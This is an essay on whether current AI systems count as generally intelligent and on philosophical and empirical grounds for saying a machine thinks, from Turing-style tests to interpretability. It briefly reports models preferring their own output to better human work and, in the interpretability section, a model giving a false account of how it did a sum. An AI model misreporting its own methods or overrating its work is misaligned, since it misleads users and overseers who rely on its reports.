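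These percentages show a gap between kinds of task, but most of them come without a human result on the same tasks, so they cannot show whether Astra meets a definition that mentions humans. A score of 59.3 per cent would be excellent if professionals averaged 50 and poor if they averaged 95. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline but covers only unfamiliar games.

The society's list also includes tests that nobody has run on Astra. It relies on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain through its design. It involves no comparison with human ability, though it does depend on how well the designers understand their machine. Another proposal, from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, lists ten very different tasks and treats success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.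 Passing eight is therefore meant to be close to sufficient, but no single task is necessary.

The dispute over whether AGI has arrived could continue even after it had, because people who use different definitions would go on disagreeing about the same machine. People also tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. The disagreement therefore does not show that AGI has not arrived, although Huxiu argues that it is evidence of this because a machine that had really crossed the threshold would end the argument.

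Some researchers separate generality from the human level. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Matching humans is then neither sufficient nor necessary for generality. On this view, AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because a model that predicts text well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Ben Goertzel, who helped to found the field, also calls the human level "an arbitrary point", but he doubts that current systems qualify because they lack a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel and Bach would still disagree with Agüera y Arcas if everyone stopped using people as the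 threshold.

### One record and two verdicts

The achievements and failures of late 2026 show how much the choice of standard matters. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result shows that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, cannot be computed with only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier AI proofs partly because some unsolved problems are just obscure. That reason does not apply to these two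 problems, which specialists regarded as central.

The same month, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65 per cent of the way to that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

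Someone who treats human-level performance as sufficient for general intelligence has to argue that the successes in proofs, conversation, coding and examinations together cover as much as one person can do. The proofs alone are not enough, because a narrow program can also outdo people, as Deep Blue did at chess. Falling short of Epoch's employees does not defeat this argument, since most adults would also fail to do those jobs to the required standard, and nobody concludes that those adults lack general intelligence.

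Someone who treats matching people as necessary for general intelligence will begin with the failures, and more proofs will not change their mind. A model that cannot tell its key findings from the rest still lacks something that good researchers have. But Epoch's standard is for specialists, and anyone who requires it for general intelligence has to deny that most people are generally intelligent. If the requirement is to match a well-educated adult, the Epoch study is only indirect evidence. The study does bear directly on OpenAI's definition, which is about outperforming people at work. Six models all fell short of one employer's standard, which is evidence against Brockman's claim under that definition. However, one organisation's tasks are a small sample of the economy, and two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

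Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They argue that an odd error alone does not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent work of one kind does not show that it has broad abilities. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without arbitrary choices. They also ask why humans should be the standard when apes, for example, presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling.

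This fits the evidence better than either verdict, but it doesn't remove the need to compare. To call a record broad or narrow, someone has to decide which goals and environments matter, and most people will choose those that matter to humans. The record also belongs to several systems. AGI Society makes this point about a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra wrote the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The combined best results of every laboratory's models show the state of the technology, not the intelligence of any one machine.

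### Practical uses of a human baseline

People who forecast the effects of AI on jobs need to compare machines with workers, whatever they think about minds. An employer choosing between a person and a program wants to know which does the work better, how reliable each is and what each costs. Reliability makes a large difference. Huxiu reports that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 per cent. An AI system left to run a small shop in San Francisco fell behind with the rent and lost $62,000 in four months.

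Even a good comparison of abilities is not enough to predict employment. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, because it measures general mental abilities rather than the specialised skills that employers pay for. A machine could also transform one occupation while scoring badly on everything else. Early evidence on jobs is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also cites a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than expected.

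Safety commitments also rely on human comparisons. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another careful project that comes close to building AGI and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on the charter's definition of AGI, which requires a hard-to-check judgement about how machines compare with people at most paid work. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once had a clause that took effect when AGI arrived. According to Huxiu, the two companies have replaced it with a fixed term, which avoids disputes over whether AGI has arrived.

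A threshold set at general parity with humans could also be reached too late to be useful for safety. A system might surpass experts at one dangerous task while still failing at something any child can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument applies here, because testers should not infer from a silly mistake that the system is weak elsewhere. For safety, it makes more sense to test whether the machine can match a trained specialist on each dangerous task separately.

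### Tests borrowed from people

Human comparisons can be useful and still distort research if nobody uses anything else. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that this has happened with language models. They first measured how often researchers describe their systems in human terms. Their method asks a language model how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of the system's name in a sentence, compared with words for things, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

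A = log(P(human pronoun) ÷ P(non-human pronoun))

A score above zero means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Among 158,847 computer-science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share with at least one such sentence rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. For abstracts about language models, the share rose to 48 per cent.

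These figures show how researchers write, but they are weak evidence of what researchers assume, and they cannot show that comparing models with humans held back any discovery. Ibrahim and Cheng's examples support their case better. Developers usually split text into pieces that look like words or parts of words, which suits human readers, but models that process raw bytes may cope better with spelling errors. Many researchers have models reason in written steps, as a person might on paper, but other methods let a model work through a problem in its internal states without putting each step into words.

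They object that tests designed for people reveal where a model's abilities overlap with human ones but can miss failures that only a model would have. They accept that comparison with people has led to real advances, and that some of it may be unavoidable for systems that learn from human writing and talk to human users. So they want researchers to keep the human tests and add others. One approach they recommend, from Thomas McCoy and colleagues, starts from what the system was trained to do. A language model learns to predict text, so its accuracy may depend on how common a task is in its training data. For example, a code that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet is common on the internet, while one that moves them 12 places is rare. A model might decode the first and fail at the second, but a person working by hand would find them equally tedious, so an examiner writing for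 people would have no reason to set both.

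## What else could justify saying that a machine thinks?

An employer or a regulator can learn what a machine can do by comparing its scores with people's, but the comparison does not settle whether the machine is thinking. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed other grounds for saying that a machine thinks, which are easier to compare with an invented case. Suppose a language model proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Its developers first trained it to predict human writing, then rewarded it for proofs that passed a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. It has no camera and no body. In conversation, anyone can tell within a minute that it is a machine, because it answers too fast, writes like a textbook and says that it is one.

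This model, here called the prover, is based on the OpenAI models that proved the local smoothing conjecture, with the details simplified. It would lose Turing's game, but Turing accepted that a thinking machine might lose, so any argument about whether it thinks has to rest on something else.

### A body among real objects

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, replaces Turing's typed test with the Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must do everything people can do with real objects and other people, and its performance must be indistinguishable from a person's. It doesn't have to look human, because he thinks appearance is no reason to deny that something has a mind.

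Harnad's main reason for adding a body is that words cannot get all their meaning from other words. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language will find each meaningless string of symbols defined by more of them. He calls this the symbol grounding problem, and argues that a speaker must learn at least some words by perceiving and handling the things they name.

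Harnad also argues that Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't work against a robot. The argument depends on Searle being able to do everything the machine does and still understand nothing. If the machine can see and Searle receives only the output of its cameras, he is not doing everything it does, so his failure to see proves nothing about the whole system. If he does the cameras' job by looking at the objects himself, he sees them. This answers one objection to the claim that the robot thinks but doesn't show that it does, and Harnad accepts that no such test can guarantee a mind. He thinks a robot that passed would deserve the same benefit of the doubt that people give one another.

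So passing is a sufficient reason to credit the robot with a mind, though not proof that it has one. Harnad does not say that every thinker must pass, and he grants that blind people have minds. But he thinks nobody could talk sensibly for long without some experience of objects. He later ranked such tests in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, from imitating fragments of human ability, to typed conversation, to the robot's performance, to matching what happens inside the body.

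The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Larry Hauser with the objection that the robot is unnecessary if conversation already requires its abilities. Language models have weakened both this objection and the belief that conversation requires those abilities, because they have done well in 15-minute conversations without a robot's experience. Harnad could hardly imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" on hearsay alone. Fifteen minutes is far short of that, but the models have got further on human writing than his argument would suggest.

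A worse difficulty is that the Total Turing Test requires a candidate to match humans in all their abilities at once. A dog would fail, and so would the prover, which cannot pick up a cup. If passing the test only earns a candidate the benefit of the doubt, these failures are very weak evidence that the dog or the prover doesn't think.

### An output its makers cannot explain

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, object that Turing's game rewards tricks. They argue that programmers who know how their program fools people know better than anyone that there is no mind behind it. They therefore propose a different test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a machine passes if it produces some output through processes it can repeat, not through a hardware fault, and its designer cannot explain how it did so from the machine's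 structure, stored knowledge and basic functions.

They named the test after Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in the 1840s. On their account, she held that people should believe computers have minds only when they originate things. That makes originality necessary. They offer the test as a better way to detect minds, so they seem to treat passing it as sufficient too. When Mind Matters (2020) asked Bringsjord what would convince him, he chose a good novel, provided he could check that nobody had stored it, or passages from it, in the machine. He does not expect this soon. He told Vice that if intelligence includes free will of the fullest kind, it is extremely hard to see how machines will ever achieve it.

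The main difficulty is deciding how detailed the designer's explanation has to be. If it must trace how the machine produced a particular output, even a neural network's most ordinary sentences pass the test, because its developers cannot follow them through billions of numbers. If a general account is enough, the developers can explain the prover's theorem by saying that they trained it on mathematics and rewarded correct proofs. But a teacher could explain a student's theorem in much the same way, so by that standard no human would be original either. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether any level of explanation separates people from machines.

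The test also measures the designers' knowledge as much as the machine's abilities. If researchers later worked out exactly how the prover found its proof, the prover would no longer pass, even though it had not changed.

Mark Riedl's 2014 version avoids this problem. As *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) explains, the machine has to create something of a given type, such as a story, that meets criteria a person has set in ordinary language. Doing this no worse than an average person is strong evidence of intelligence. A referee rejects any task that would be unrealistic for an average person. That rule keeps the test fair, but it means the prover could get no credit for a theorem that an average person could not have proved.

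### Words with a history

The philosopher Donald Davidson agreed with Turing that meaningful speech is a mark of thought, but denied that typed messages can show whether a machine means anything. If a computer types sensible answers in English, they must draw on knowledge of English and of the world, but that knowledge may be the programmer's. To find out whether the machine means what it types, an interrogator would have to watch it respond to things they can both observe, so Davidson's version of the test puts the machine in view. He also dropped the human competitor, since something might think and still be easy to tell from a person.

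Davidson thinks that giving the right responses is not enough without the right history. He imagines someone who learned the word "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but are not, which he calls cogs. When this person calls a real dog a dog, they are mistaken, because they use the word to mean cogs. If a programmer equips a computer to type "dog" whenever a dog is in range, and the computer has never learned anything from dogs, there is no reason to think it means anything by the word.

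Davidson also held that a machine cannot have just one belief. A machine that stores the time of a Tuesday flight from Turin to London does not know when the flight leaves unless it also knows what a flight is, where Turin is and that Tuesday is a day of the week. In his view, thought requires a history of learning from the world, a large stock of other thoughts, and behaviour that a human interpreter could make sense of. He believed that a machine could meet the last condition only if it physically resembled a person in important ways. An interpreter who watched a machine for long enough and found that it met all these conditions would have sufficient grounds to credit it with thought.

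Davidson accepted an awkward consequence of his view. Suppose lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of him, which greets his friends and answers questions as he would. Davidson held that the copy has no thoughts, because it has no past. Yet from the first minute it would be as good at philosophy as he was. Anyone who finds that absurd will want to say that history is evidence of thought rather than part of what thought is.

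Mathematics is a hard case for this view. Nobody comes across polynomials the way people come across dogs, so a mathematician's use of the word "polynomial" cannot rest on that sort of contact. It rests on years of calculating and finding out which arguments work. The prover has a similar history, since the proof checker rejected its mistakes during training. Its use of "polynomial" may therefore be nearly as well grounded as a student's, although its use of "dog" is much less well grounded. Davidson would probably still not credit it with thought, because he held that nothing can think about one subject without having many thoughts about ordinary things. But even if thinking about dogs requires contact with dogs, it does not follow that every thought requires a life among such objects.

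### Prediction by belief and desire

Dennett, who defended the Turing test with his quick-probe assumption, also had a general account of what it is to have beliefs. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics. We can rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or we can take the "intentional stance", which Freire and colleagues describe as treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. Somebody playing a chess computer cannot work out what its circuits will do, but can suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will take an undefended queen.

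Dennett holds that a thing really has beliefs if and only if people can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The usual complaint about Dennett's intentional stance is that it lets too many things count as having beliefs. One can say, for example, that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett allowed that the thermostat has something like a very simple belief, and thought that people differ from it in degree. He excluded a lectern because describing it as wanting to stay where it is doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. Block's lookup table is a harder case, because the stance would work as well on the table as on a person. Dennett has to credit the table with beliefs or fall back on the fact that nobody can build it.

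People also adopt the intentional stance easily. Freire and colleagues cite a film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Dennett's criterion depends on whether the predictions come true, so such an impression is not enough. The ease with which people form these impressions is still a reason to write the predictions down before watching what a machine does.

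The prover does well by this criterion while it works on mathematics. If it has noticed that a lemma, a minor result on the way to the theorem, fails when n = 2, one can predict that it will add the condition n > 2 or try another route. Nobody could predict that from a list of its internal numbers. Its odd manner in conversation doesn't matter, because the stance assumes that an agent is rational, not that it is human. But if the prover relied on a lemma in one paragraph and denied it in the next, the predictions would start to fail, and there would be less reason to say that it believed anything about that lemma.

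### Ruling out simpler explanations

Animal psychologists cannot question their subjects, and they have learned to distrust impressive performances. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of his sight. Hans had been watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number.

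Experimenters can use the same method when nobody is giving cues. In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave capuchin monkeys a clear tube with a treat inside and a hole in the floor that served as a trap. A monkey had to push the treat out with a stick from the end that kept it away from the hole. One of the four monkeys learned to do this reliably, as if she understood that the treat would fall in. The experimenters then turned the tube over so that the hole was on top and could not catch anything. She still inserted the stick at the end farther from the treat, so a rule about distance explained her success without any understanding of the trap.

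The method requires a task on which the ability and the simpler explanation predict different results. A single success is not sufficient to show that an animal has the ability, but each simpler explanation that fails makes it more reasonable to credit the animal with it. Success is not necessary either, because a subject with the ability may fail for an unrelated reason. Adult humans often avoid the harmless trap too, although they know that treats cannot fall up into it, so the monkey's avoidance is weaker evidence of a lack of understanding than it seems.

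The main difficulty is that a determined sceptic can nearly always think of another simple rule, and people disagree about which explanations are simple. The method also examines one ability at a time, so someone still has to decide which abilities together amount to thinking.

The simpler explanations for the prover's success are that it found the proof in its training text or pieced it together from the proof of a very similar theorem. Experimenters could search the text, then give the prover 20 altered versions of the theorem, half of them false, and ask which are true. A model that recognised only the general look of the problem would have to guess, and guessing gets 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts. If the prover did that well and also supplied proofs and counterexamples, this would be strong evidence that it can reason about the subject, regardless of how well it converses.

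### Looking inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reaches its answers. In one experiment, the model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Dallas and Austin may occur together so often in the training text that the model associates one directly with the other. Or the model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, then recalled the capital of Texas.

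The researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced how the features affected one another. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for the idea of a capital, activated others that made the model more likely to say "Austin". The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both the route through Texas and the direct one at once.

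The tracing gave them only a hypothesis, since the substitute model does not behave exactly like the original. They tested it on the original model by replacing the Texas features with California features recorded from a similar sentence about Oakland. The sentence still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", though the researchers had to insert some of the replacements that were not American states more strongly.

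If the answer had depended only on an association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would not have produced the new state's capital. The model therefore had an intermediate result that it never wrote down, and a later step that worked on whatever value it received. That is reasoning in a modest sense, since the model used one fact to reach another, though the reasoning is very short. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the sentences they tried.

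Their study also shows that a model's own description of its method is unreliable. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the total along one path, worked out the last digit, 5, along another, and combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. That explanation was false, but it would be mechanistic chauvinism to count the model's unfamiliar method against it.

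There is no agreed list of processes that amount to thinking, which makes it difficult to judge a machine by looking inside it. Most people who deny that Block's table thinks would say that thinking requires more than retrieving stored answers, but nobody has said convincingly how much more would be sufficient. Examining the prover this way would mean finding its intermediate lemmas inside the network, changing one and checking whether the later steps change accordingly. The 2025 method explained how a model chose a single word, whereas a research proof may take thousands of steps.

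### The verdicts on the prover

| Ground for saying that a machine thinks | Is meeting it sufficient? | Is meeting it necessary? | Verdict on the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Yes, for Turing | No | Fails, which settles nothing |
| Total Turing Test | A good reason, but no guarantee | Not strictly | Fails, which settles little |
| Lovelace test | Apparently | Yes | Depends on how detailed an explanation has to be |
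| Davidson's history of contact with the world | Yes, with his other conditions | Yes | Probably does not think |
| Intentional stance | Yes | Yes | Has beliefs about mathematics |
| Methods of animal psychology | For one ability at a time | No | Can reason about the subject, if it copes with altered theorems |
| Internal workings | No agreed standard | Must do more than retrieve answers | Open |

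Davidson and Dennett disagree about the prover even if they agree on every fact about it. Davidson asks how its words came to have meaning, while Dennett asks only whether we can predict what it does by crediting it with beliefs. Proving more theorems would not change Davidson's mind, but using a robot body for a few years might.

### Thought without consciousness

A being is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if it has experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Harnad does not separate consciousness from thought. He treats "Does it understand?" and "Can it really see?" as ways of asking whether there is "somebody home", so no test of performance could fully satisfy him. Dennett's criterion and psychologists' tests on animals do not depend on experience in this way. People also do some mental work without being conscious of it. Schwitzgebel's book draft *AI and Consciousness*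 gives the example of a person who tries to recall ancient Chinese philosophers, and some process finds the names without bringing irrelevant German ones to mind. So someone can say that the prover reasons about polynomials and still doubt that it feels anything.

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, argue that likeness to humans is weak evidence of consciousness in a system that people built to resemble humans. They compare this to mimicry in nature. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid their wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies evolved a similar pattern because it deters predators. A monarch's wings are good evidence that it is toxic, but a viceroy's are not, because the effect on predators is enough to explain the pattern. The viceroy may still be toxic, but showing that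 takes other evidence.

A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on is a mimic in the same sense. When a person says the word, it normally indicates an intention to greet. The toy makes the sound because its designers knew how children would take it. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are much more complicated mimics. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model only to make its output match human text, which readers will find meaningful. If the human texts had been different, the model's answers would have been different too, even if the world were the same. Its sentences about feelings therefore do not support the conclusion that it has feelings, as the same sentences would if a person wrote them.

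Schwitzgebel and Pober think people should presume that a visitor from another planet is conscious until they learn otherwise. It would be a strange coincidence if, among all the species in the universe that build spacecraft and cooperate, only humans were conscious. A robot that behaved just as impressively might not deserve that presumption if its makers had modelled its behaviour on ours. Unlike Davidson, Schwitzgebel and Pober treat a system's history only as evidence of whether it has a mind. They don't claim that history determines this.

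The argument removes one reason for thinking that a machine is conscious, but it does not show that any machine lacks consciousness. It applies clearly to the Turing test results, since GPT-4.5 passed only when Jones and Bergen gave it a human character to play.

Schwitzgebel and Pober also apply the argument to knowledge, which is closer to thought. When a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, this indicates that they know it. When ChatGPT writes the same sentence, Schwitzgebel and Pober say, one cannot infer that it knows, because its imitation of human text is enough to explain the sentence. So the argument carries over to thought when the evidence is fluent, human-sounding prose.

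The mimicry objection has much less force against the prover's theorem. No human text contained the proof, and the checker accepts a step because it is valid, whether or not it sounds human. *AI and Consciousness* makes a similar exception for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, so its training made it good at Go and not merely similar to a good player. A calculator is not a mimic either, because it follows the rules of arithmetic.

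The prover is a mixed case, because its vocabulary and style come from human writing. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that mimicry still explains most of what current language models do, even after developers have rewarded them for correct answers. But they point out that a mimic may have to acquire the ability it imitates if its judge is demanding enough. For example, the easiest way to act reliably as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. A proof checker is extremely demanding, and the easiest way to produce proofs it accepts on new problems may be to reason correctly. Lindsey's experiment supports this in a small way, since a model that had learned mainly by matching text had acquired a real intermediate step.

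Escaping the mimicry argument does not prove that something thinks. AlphaGo and calculators escape it, and hardly anyone believes that a calculator thinks. But thought can be tested in other ways, such as by giving a model altered theorems or changing its internal steps. No comparable tests exist for consciousness, because no scientific theory of it has general support and a machine may describe pain in exactly the words a person in pain would use.
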